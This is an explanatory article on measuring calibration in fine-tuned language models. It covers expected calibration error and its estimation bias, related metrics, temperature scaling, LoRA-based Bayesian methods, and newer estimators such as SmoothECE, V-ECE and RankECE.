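# Expected calibration error and uncertainty estimates in fine-tuned language models

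## What calibration is and how expected calibration error is computed

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a forecaster or model gives its answers match the share of those answers that are right. If rain falls on about 70 of the 100 days for which a weather service gave a 70% chance of rain, the service is calibrated at that level. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain fell only half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more. Researchers now apply the same check to neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, because people and software act on the probabilities these models produce. For example, a hospital that sends a model's doubtful diagnoses to a doctor needs reliable probabilities to decide which ones to send.

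Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual single-number measure of how far a model is from being calibrated. It is especially important in research on fine-tuning, the further training of a general language model on data for one task. Researchers have proposed a series of methods, many of them Bayesian, for getting better probabilities out of fine-tuned models. According to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), nearly all of these methods are tested by fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice questions and comparing accuracy, ECE and negative log-likelihood. ECE has known faults, but they are easier to understand after seeing how it is computed.

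### Confidence and the top answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next it computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, the model's distribution over the options is the probabilities of the four letters, rescaled to sum to one. If the options are longer texts, each option's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Brom and Weigang (2026) note in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that these products can add up to less than one, since the model also gives some probability to other text it might write.

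Confidence is the number between 0 and 1 that a model, or a method applied to it, attaches to its answer as the probability that the answer is right. On multiple-choice questions it is normally the largest of the option probabilities. There are other ways to get such a number, for example by asking the model to state a percentage, or by sampling many answers and counting how often they agree. The definition of calibration does not depend on the route. Write Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the correct one and C for the confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated when

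P(Ŷ = Y | C = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, 80 of 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 will differ from the outcome by either 0.3 or 0.7. Lane (2025) explains in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that ten answers with a confidence of 0.7 are perfectly calibrated as a set if seven of them are right.

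The condition also concerns only the option that the model chose. Lane calls this confidence or top-label calibration and finds it the most common form in the literature. There are two stricter forms. Class-wise calibration requires the probability of every option, chosen or not, to match how often that option is correct. Multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match at once. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that must decide whether an image shows a person, an animal or no creature. Suppose two outputs both put 0.7 on "no creature", but one puts most of the remaining 0.3 on a person and the other on an animal. The car should perhaps behave differently in the two cases, but the outputs are identical for top-label calibration because it uses only the 0.7.

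### Expected calibration error

Confidence varies continuously, so a finite test set rarely has many answers with exactly the same confidence, and nobody can check the condition above at each value. ECE therefore groups answers of similar confidence into bins. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) defined it this way, with ten bins, in *Binary Classifier Calibration*. They repeated the definition a year later in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which later authors usually cite. Their version was for binary classifiers, and it compares the share of positive cases in each bin with the mean predicted probability of the positive class.

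Guo and colleagues used the form that is now standard, which bins answers by confidence in the chosen class and compares that confidence with accuracy. The original definition can put the same prediction in a different bin. If a model gives the positive class a probability of 0.1, the prediction goes in a low bin under the original definition but a high bin under the newer one, because the model's confidence in the negative class is 0.9.

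The computation divides the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width and sorts the n answers into them by confidence. For each bin m, let nₘ be the number of answers, acc(m) the share of them that are right and conf(m) their mean confidence. Then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Each bin contributes the size of its gap to the expected calibration error, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, as did Brom and Weigang nine years later.

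For example, a model might answer 100 questions, each with two options. Of its 50 answers with a confidence of 0.95, 42 are right; of the 30 at 0.75, 21 are right; and of the 20 at 0.55, 12 are right. With either 10 or 15 bins, each group falls into its own bin and the other bins are empty.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
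| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Papers report this value as 0.08, 8% or 8.0.

Subtracting overall accuracy from mean confidence, without using bins, can understate miscalibration because overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. Here mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.75, so the difference is 0.06, while ECE is 0.08. The answers at 0.75 and 0.95 are overconfident, but those at 0.55 are underconfident, since 60% of them are right, and the sum is 0.055 + 0.015 − 0.010 = 0.06. ECE takes the absolute value within each bin before adding, so gaps in different bins cannot offset each other. The plain difference is never larger than ECE, and the two are equal only if no two bins err in opposite directions.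 The plain difference is still useful because its sign shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall, which ECE does not show.

A reliability diagram shows the bin-by-bin detail that the ECE reduces to a single number. It plots accuracy on the vertical axis against confidence on the horizontal axis, with one point or bar per bin. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, while points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. In the example, the point at (0.95, 0.84) is well below the diagonal, the point at (0.75, 0.70) is slightly below it, and the point at (0.55, 0.60) is slightly above. Lane recommends placing each marker at the bin's mean confidence rather than its centre, because answers often cluster near one edge. The diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so Guo and colleagues printed a histogram of confidences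 above theirs. In the example, half of the answers belong to the point at 0.95, which is why that bin contributes more than two thirds of the ECE.

They trained LeNet, a small network design from 1998, to sort images into 100 categories, and its ECE was 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, a much newer design, made fewer errors on the same images but had an ECE of 16.53%, nearly all of it from overconfidence. Most of the networks they tested, on images and on text, had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

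### Negative log-likelihood, Brier score and AUROC

Papers on calibration usually report other measures beside ECE, and three of them recur throughout the work on fine-tuned models. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how much probability the model put on the correct answers. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the correct answer of question i, then

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

with the natural logarithm. Lower is better, and zero would mean a probability of 1 on every correct answer. In the example each question has two options, so pᵢ equals the confidence where the model is right and one minus the confidence where it is wrong. A right answer at 0.95 costs 0.05 and a wrong one costs 3.00, about 58 times as much. The mean over all 100 answers is 0.582, and the eight wrong answers at 0.95 account for 41% of it. There is no upper limit: as the probability of the correct answer goes to zero,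 the cost grows without bound. NLL is also the quantity that ordinary training minimises, under the name of cross-entropy loss.

The Brier score measures the mean squared distance between probability and outcome. With cᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and aᵢ equal to 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − aᵢ)²

Lower is again better, and a single answer can score at most 1. The example scores 0.186. Brier's own formula adds up the squared differences over all the options of a question, not just the chosen one. With two options, this doubles the score, to 0.371 here, and the range becomes 0 to 2. Both versions are in use, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

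Brier designed the score to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", that is, from issuing a forecast they did not believe because it would score better. NLL and the Brier score both remove this incentive because they are proper scoring rules, meaning that their expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. For example, if an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25, and reporting 1 gives 0.30.

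AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ · P(C⁺ = C⁻)

where C⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and C⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The example has 75 right and 25 wrong answers, hence 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 882 of them, and 621 are ties. That gives (882 + 310.5) / 1,875, or 0.636, which is modest.

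AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore relies on it for confidences that models state in words, which often rank answers sensibly but on a badly distorted scale. In the example, replacing the confidences 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with the observed accuracies, 0.84, 0.70 and 0.60, reduces ECE from 0.08 to zero but leaves AUROC at 0.636, because the order is the same. NLL improves from 0.582 to 0.538 and the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.178. The remaining loss comes from the model's limited ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which assigning new confidences to the three groups cannot fix.

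### Temperature scaling

In practice nobody can read the right confidences off the test answers in advance. The simplest realistic correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides all of a model's logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, which approach equality across all options as T grows. A temperature below 1 sharpens them. The largest logit stays the largest, so the chosen answer and the accuracy don't change. To find T, one picks the value that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples not used in training. The search takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to fit.

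The 100 answers above can serve as these held-out examples. With two options, confidence equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)), where d is the difference between the two logits and T is the temperature. At T = 1, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a difference of 2.94. The NLL of the 100 answers is lowest at a temperature of about 1.69. Dividing the difference by this temperature gives 2.94 / 1.69 = 1.74, which lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.85, close to the observed accuracy of 0.84. The same temperature lowers a confidence of 0.75 to 0.66 and one of 0.55 to 0.53.

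On these answers, ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.033 and NLL from 0.582 to 0.541, close to the 0.538 achieved by choosing the temperature in hindsight. But calibration worsens for the least confident group, because its confidence was already too low and a temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards one half. Temperature scaling suits models that err in the same direction throughout, since a single temperature cannot raise some confidences and lower others.

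AUROC is again unchanged in the example. With three or more options, it can change slightly because the effect of T then depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other options, so two questions with similar confidence can swap ranks.

Real networks often err in one direction. On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%, and on the image tasks it beat methods with many more parameters. It takes almost no compute, so it is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods.

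### Fine-tuning, LoRA adapters and the Bayesian model average

The more elaborate methods change fine-tuning itself. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a trained model and adjusts them step by step to raise the probability of the correct outputs in a new, usually much smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task, which for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, means 175 billion weights.

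Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which most of the Bayesian methods build on. The bulk of a network's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ as it is and learns a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

h = W₀x + (α / r) · BAx

Here h is the layer's output and α is a constant that sets the size of the correction. If W₀ turns d input numbers into k output numbers, A has r rows and d columns and B has k rows and r columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training changes only A and B, which together form the LoRA adapter.

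A low-rank adapter holds far fewer numbers than the weight matrix it adapts. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, a rank used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), its adapter holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only some of the matrices at rank 4. By their count, a hundred adapted versions then need about 354 gigabytes, including one shared base model, instead of 35 terabytes. This makes it practical to keep many versions of a fine-tuned model, or a probability distribution over versions.

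Ordinary fine-tuning yields one set of weights, a point estimate. Papers label it MLE, for maximum likelihood estimate, or MAP, for maximum a posteriori, when training includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, objects that this stakes everything on a single hypothesis, although many different settings of a large network fit a limited set of examples about equally well and disagree on new inputs. He blames the overconfidence of standard training largely on this. The Bayesian alternative keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over weight settings given the training data, and averages the predictions of all settings according to their probability. With Δ for the adapter's weights and D for the fine-tuning data, the Bayesian model average is

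p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, Δ) p(Δ | D) dΔ ≈ (1/N) Σₙ p(y | x, W₀, Δₙ)

The integral can't be solved exactly for a language model, so practitioners draw N adapters Δₙ from an approximate posterior, run the model with each, and average the predicted probabilities. Samplawski and colleagues use ten draws. Suppose three draws give option A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The average is 0.75, which is lower than two of the three individual predictions. When the draws agree, averaging changes nothing. An ensemble averages predictions in the same way, but uses adapters from separate training runs. Wilson regards it as an approximation to the Bayesian average, since each run tends to end at a different good solution.

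Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous data and remains however many examples the model has trained on. For example, if a question's wording fits two of its options equally well, the model should not assign either a confidence near 1. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few examples to determine which weights are right, so more examples reduce it. The spread of the posterior represents only epistemic uncertainty. As the fine-tuning data grow, the posterior narrows and the Bayesian average approaches the point estimate's prediction.

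## Estimation error: why a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero

The worked example treated the share of right answers in each bin as the model's true accuracy at that confidence. On a real test set, that share is only an estimate. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and a bin holds 50 such answers. The model may well get 37 or 43 of them right instead of 40, a gap of 6 percentage points either way. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling, so chance alone raises the score above zero.

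Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect with a simulated model that is perfectly calibrated by design. They fitted a smooth probability distribution to the confidences of a 110-layer ResNet on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Each run drew 200 confidences from this distribution and marked each answer right or wrong at random, so that an answer with a confidence of 0.93 had a 0.93 chance of being right. The true calibration error was zero, but over a million runs, the error computed with 15 equal-width bins was systematically well above zero. In related simulations with 5,000 answers per run, it could still be off by 2 percentage points.

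Roelofs and colleagues squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives large gaps more weight than the usual ECE does. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an exact formula for the squared version when a calibrated model's predicted probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. With K equal-width bins and n predictions, the expected squared error is very nearly K / (6n). For 15 bins and 200 predictions, the square root of this is 11 percentage points. For 5,000 predictions it is 2.2, in line with the simulation.

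The bias is largest for calibrated models and generally shrinks as the true error grows. It also depends on how the confidences are distributed. Roelofs and colleagues found that, with 200 answers, a score of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%.

In simulations fitted to ten real image classifiers, equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of answers, gave a smaller bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator tested. Image classifiers are often very confident, so equal-width bins put most answers in the top bin and leave too few in each of the others to estimate accuracy well. The advantage of equal-count bins was smaller on ImageNet, where the confidences were less skewed.

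### The noise floor

The score that a perfectly calibrated model can expect from chance alone is the noise floor of ECE. It follows from a short calculation. Take a bin of n answers with a true accuracy of p, equal to the confidence. The observed accuracy is the average of n outcomes that are each 1 or 0, so it has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Unless n is very small, its distribution is close to a normal curve. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected absolute gap is therefore

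E|acc − p| ≈ √(2p(1−p) / (πn))

For 50 answers at a confidence of 0.8, this comes to 4.5 percentage points. The floor of the ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. With ten equal-count bins evenly covering confidences from 0.5 to 1, the floor is about 4.4 points for 500 answers and 1.4 points for 5,000. In this setting it is very close to one divided by the square root of the total number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Using more bins raises the floor because each bin holds fewer answers. With 15 bins, it is 5.4 points for 500 answers.

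The floor adds less to the expected score as the true calibration gap grows. If a model is overconfident by 10 points on 50 answers, again with a true accuracy of 0.8, the expected observed gap is 10.2 points, because chance rarely reverses the sign of so large a gap. The expected observed gap is 6.2 points for a true gap of 5, and 4.8 for a true gap of 2, barely more than the 4.5 of a calibrated model. Removing the last 2 points of miscalibration would therefore lower the expected score by only 0.3 points. ECE on a small test set can separate a badly overconfident model from a good one, but it is little help in deciding which of two good models is better.

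### What common test sets can resolve

Four multiple-choice benchmarks appear often in work on fine-tuned language models. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge contain school science questions, WinoGrande contains sentences with a gap to fill with one of two nouns, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. The test answers for WinoGrande and BoolQ aren't public, so researchers usually score models on their validation questions.

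The table shows the results of the calculation above for each benchmark, again with ten equal-count bins and confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. The last two columns give the difference in ECE that two equally good methods would exceed by chance about one time in twenty if their errors were unrelated. All values except the number of questions are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Noise floor | Chance difference, both calibrated | Chance difference, both overconfident by 10 points |
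|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, test | 500 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, test | 1,172 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| WinoGrande, validation | 1,267 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ, validation | 3,270 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

ARC-Challenge also has a validation set of 299 questions, on which the floor is 5.7 points. On OpenBookQA, a fall in ECE from 15 to 5 is far too large to be chance, but a difference between 5 and 4 means very little. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model tend to miss many of the same questions, so the difference between their scores is less noisy than the table suggests. The size of this reduction in noise depends on the pair, and one can estimate it by repeatedly resampling the questions and recomputing both scores.

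The floor is lower when confidences are bunched near 1, because p(1−p) is small there. If the confidences of 500 answers are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, the floor with ten equal-count bins is 2.3 points instead of 4.4. On the same questions, an ECE of 3 can therefore be above the floor for a very confident model and below it for a less confident one.

Papers often attach an error bar to ECE by fine-tuning several times with different random seeds. The spread across seeds measures how much the result depends on the training run, but not the noise from the test set, because every run uses the same questions. If a benchmark's 500 questions are a little harder than the population they came from, all the runs look overconfident together, and their scores may agree closely. Averaging over more seeds does not remove this shared error. Bootstrapping, which resamples the questions with replacement,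 does capture test-set noise, but the resampling adds more noise, which raises ECE further.

Roelofs and colleagues also simulated models with known miscalibration to find how large it must be for a test to detect it, allowing a 5% false alarm rate. With fewer than 500 answers, the error had to exceed 10 percentage points for reliable detection, and detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers. When a model errs in one direction, the plain difference between mean confidence and accuracy is a more sensitive check, because it takes no absolute values within bins and chance errors can cancel. In the table's setting, the standard error of this difference on 500 questions is about 1.8 points, so an overall overconfidence of 4 points would be detectable.

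### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Binning can also make ECE too low. ECE compares averages within each bin, so overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin offset each other. Suppose a bin from 0.9 to 1 holds 50 answers with a confidence of 0.91, 47 of them correct, and 50 with a confidence of 0.99, 48 of them correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the model is underconfident by 3 percentage points on the first group and overconfident by 3 on the second.

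Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also showed that, for any choice of bins, the binned error can be zero while the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Kumar and colleagues looked for this cancellation in a VGG16 image classifier on ImageNet. They recalibrated it with Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling that fits a simple curve to the confidences, then measured its error on 25,000 images with various numbers of bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. They conclude that earlier papers had understated the error of recalibrated models. Their measurements support this, but a rise with the number of bins doesn't prove cancellation by itself, since finer bins also raise the noise floor.

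*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) bounds both the error from binning and the error from the finite sample. For B equal-width bins and n test answers, the binning error is at most (1 + L)/B, where L limits how steeply true accuracy can change with confidence. The expected finite-sample error is at most √(2B log 2 / n). More bins lower the first bound but raise the second, and their sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n. Even then, the sum shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data.

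The bounds show how the error scales but are too loose to correct a particular score. With L = 1 and 500 answers, even the best choice of B gives a bound of 33 percentage points. One error raises the reported ECE and the other lowers it, so, as Futami and Fujisawa note, the reported ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error, even on average.

### Why ECE can jump

More data would not solve every problem, because even the exact ECE can change a lot when a model's confidence barely changes. Suppose half the questions are of a type that a model always gets right, half are of a type it always gets wrong, and it gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Half of its answers are right, so its ECE is zero, although its confidence doesn't distinguish the two types. If its confidence then rises to 0.501 on the first type and falls to 0.499 on the second, every answer at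 0.501 is right and every answer at 0.499 is wrong. The ECE is now 0.499, even though each confidence moved by only 0.001 and in the right direction.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves this discontinuity with a similar example. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version with continuous predictions, in which an arbitrarily small tilt of a constant prediction raises ECE from zero to one half.

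Binning does not always prevent the jump. Ten equal-width bins have an edge at exactly 0.5, which separates the answers at 0.499 from those at 0.501 and gives an ECE of 0.499. With 15 bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, so the ECE is zero.

Extreme jumps in binned ECE may be rare in practice, at least for trained image classifiers. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) reports that, in experiments on such models, binned ECE closely tracked a continuous alternative obtained by adding a little noise to the logits.

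The same instability limits every estimator. When confidence varies continuously, almost every value in a test set occurs only once. Near a confidence of 0.5, one model's answers might each be right with probability 0.5, while another's might be right or wrong depending on a distant decimal digit of the confidence. The first model is calibrated and the second is badly miscalibrated, but finite samples from the two can look the same.

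Adapting a theorem from the textbook, Chatterjee and Barber show that if a model's possible outputs include an interval around some value c, then for any method of estimating the squared ECE from n examples, there is a data distribution on which the average estimate is wrong by at least c(1−c)/2. At c = 0.5 this bound is 0.125, on a scale that ends at 1, and it does not shrink as n grows. Guaranteeing an accurate estimate requires either an assumption about the data, such as that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, or a measure other than ECE.

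The result does not apply if confidence takes only a few values, because each value then occurs often enough to check. Kumar and colleagues use this fact in a method that first fits a smooth recalibration curve and then replaces each output with the average for its bin. The calibration error of the new outputs can be measured, but all answers in the same bin now get the same confidence.

### Better estimators and what they cost

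Equal-count bins are the easiest change to make and did better in the simulations on image classifiers, but they don't always make the usual ECE less noisy. For the 500 answers with confidence between 0.9 and 1, the floor was 2.3 points with ten equal-count bins. Ten equal-width bins would put all 500 in the top bin, with a floor of 0.8 points. But with a single bin, ECE is just the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence on some answers cancels underconfidence on others. Equal-count bins also have different edges for each model, so two models' reliability diagrams can't be compared bin by bin.

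Debiasing subtracts an estimate of the noise from the score. Kumar and colleagues analysed a correction from meteorology for the squared error. In a bin with n answers and observed accuracy a, it subtracts a(1−a)/(n−1) from the squared gap, which removes the expected contribution of chance. They proved that, with this correction, the number of answers needed to estimate the squared error to a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than with the number itself.

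The usual ECE has no such simple formula because it uses absolute values, so Kumar and colleagues proposed estimating its bias by simulation. The simulation repeatedly adds random noise of the expected size to each bin's observed accuracy and recomputes ECE, then takes the average increase as the estimate of the bias. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the corrected score came much closer to the value measured on a large reference set, especially with few images or many bins. They present the method as a heuristic without a guarantee, and it removes only part of the floor. For a perfectly calibrated model, the observed gaps come only from noise, and adding independent noise of the same size raises their average size by a factor of √2, or 41%. Subtracting that increase leaves 59% of the floor, or about 2.6 points in the example with 500 answers. Debiasing also cannot recover errors that have cancelled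 inside a bin.

Roelofs and colleagues proposed the monotonic sweep to avoid choosing the number of bins by hand. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. A fall suggests the bins have become so small that noise dominates. The method assumes that true accuracy never decreases as confidence rises, which may not hold for a model whose confidence poorly predicts its errors.

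In simulations fitted to real image classifiers, the sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.35 percentage points, against 0.50 for the debiased estimator with equal-count bins. Using the sweep to choose among three recalibration methods gave the same choice as a fitted estimate of the true error for seven of ten networks, compared with three for standard ECE. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated models, where the best number of bins is four or fewer and the sweep tends to select a poor number.

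*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) replaces bins with a moving average. The method takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each answer and averages these differences over nearby confidences, weighted by a bell curve of width σ. The score, SmoothECE, is the total size of the smoothed differences. A wider curve always gives a lower or equal score, and the method uses the width at which the score equals σ. A model that scores 0.05 is therefore smoothed with a width of 0.05, and the user doesn't have to choose a width. In the example above, where a change of one thousandth moved ECE from zero to 0.499, SmoothECE moves from zero to only about 0.02.

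SmoothECE is this stable because it approximates a different quantity, the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the score always lies between half this distance and twice its square root. These limits are wide, since a distance of 0.01 allows any score from 0.005 to 0.2. SmoothECE values are not interchangeable with the ECE values in earlier papers, and chance still raises the score of a calibrated model. For 500 answers with confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, a rough calculation gives a floor of 3 points.

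The method is fast and comes with a free software package, which also draws smooth reliability diagrams. Lane notes that its error bars can be computed by bootstrapping, and warns that another metric has the same name but uses a fixed width of 0.01. Some language-model researchers use only the diagrams. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), for example, draws them with the same package but fixes the width at 0.05.

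V-ECE avoids the upward bias by using separate answers to find the errors and to measure them. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, split the test set into five parts. They fit a recalibration function g on four of them, using temperature scaling followed by a correction from decision trees, and then compute on the fifth

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ sign(g(cᵢ) − cᵢ) · (aᵢ − cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the confidence and aᵢ the outcome, as in the Brier score. The final score is the average over the five parts. The function g only has to predict whether each confidence is too low or too high. If it gets the direction right everywhere, the expected estimate equals the true ECE, and each wrong direction lowers it. For a calibrated model the expected estimate is zero whatever g predicts, because g has not seen the answers used to evaluate it. On average the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true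 error. In practice they replace negative final scores with zero, which brings back a little upward bias.

Tests of the method used 176 binary classifiers of tabular data, with simulated labels so that the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same answers for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out variants. The typical V-ECE estimate was 84% of the true value. Computing it takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 predictions on a laptop, which is little time compared with fine-tuning.

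These percentages make the gain in accuracy over simple methods look larger than it was, because ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default version of V-ECE. When Berta and colleagues ranked eight models on each dataset by their binary calibration error, estimators that reuse the same answers did better than V-ECE, which is a drawback for papers that use ECE to rank methods.

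RankECE, the proposal of Chatterjee and Barber, needs neither bins nor a fitted function. It sorts the answers by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ − cᵢ)(aᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

Neighbours have nearly the same confidence, so they provide two independent checks of calibration at that level. If the model is calibrated there, their errors average zero and so does the product. If the model is overconfident by 0.1, both errors average −0.1 and the product averages 0.01, the square of the gap. The expected value of rankECE lies between zero and the true squared ECE, and it approaches the true value quickly unless miscalibration varies sharply with confidence.

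In their example of miscalibration that binning misses, a model alternates between being 20 points underconfident and 20 points overconfident, 25 times over the range of confidence. The true squared calibration error is 0.04. With 5,000 answers, the expected rankECE is at least 0.035, while a ten-bin estimate is at most 0.016 even with unlimited data. They also tested four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, using an estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference. RankECE came closer to the reference than binned estimates, whose accuracy depended heavily on the number of bins.

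RankECE gives a squared error, which can't be compared directly with published ECE values, and a single estimate can be negative. It is also noisy on small test sets. Chatterjee and Barber derive a test for perfect calibration from it. By their formula, with 500 answers and confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the estimate must exceed about 0.013 before the test rejects calibration at the 5% level. That corresponds to a typical gap of almost 12 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, close to the limit that Roelofs and colleagues found for binned estimators with a test set of that size.

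## Constant confidence: why an uninformative model can score near zero

Noise and binning make ECE hard to estimate, but even a true ECE of zero would not show that a model's confidence is useful. A model that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, turned this into a recalibration method to see how good its results would look in a paper. The method, mean replacement recalibration, measures a model's accuracy on held-out examples and uses that number as the confidence of every later answer, without changing the answers. They applied it to a vision transformer that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, using 10,000 images for fitting and 40,000 for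 testing. All values in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.14 | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Judged by accuracy and ECE alone, mean replacement is by far the best method. It also beats histogram binning and isotonic regression, two older methods that leave an ECE of about 5 and lose some accuracy. NLL and the Brier score expose the problem with mean replacement, but a better estimator of ECE does not, since SmoothECE is also 0.18. That value is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of images, and chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.3 on average.

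The NLL more than doubles, but much of the rise is a side effect of having 1,000 classes. NLL needs a probability for every class, and mean replacement supplies only one number. Chidambaram and Ge therefore spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. For a model with accuracy p and k classes, this gives

NLL = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(k − 1)

With p = 0.8514 and k = 1,000, the first two terms add up to 0.42 and the last is 1.03. The last term comes from treating all 999 other classes as equally likely when the first choice is wrong. It would be only 0.16 with four answer options and zero with two, so NLL is a much weaker warning sign on a multiple-choice test.

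Many papers report only measures that mean replacement does well on. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential examples, including early work on question answering with language models, that report accuracy and ECE but no proper score. They want new papers to include NLL or the Brier score, but they don't dispute the earlier findings, many of which later work confirmed.

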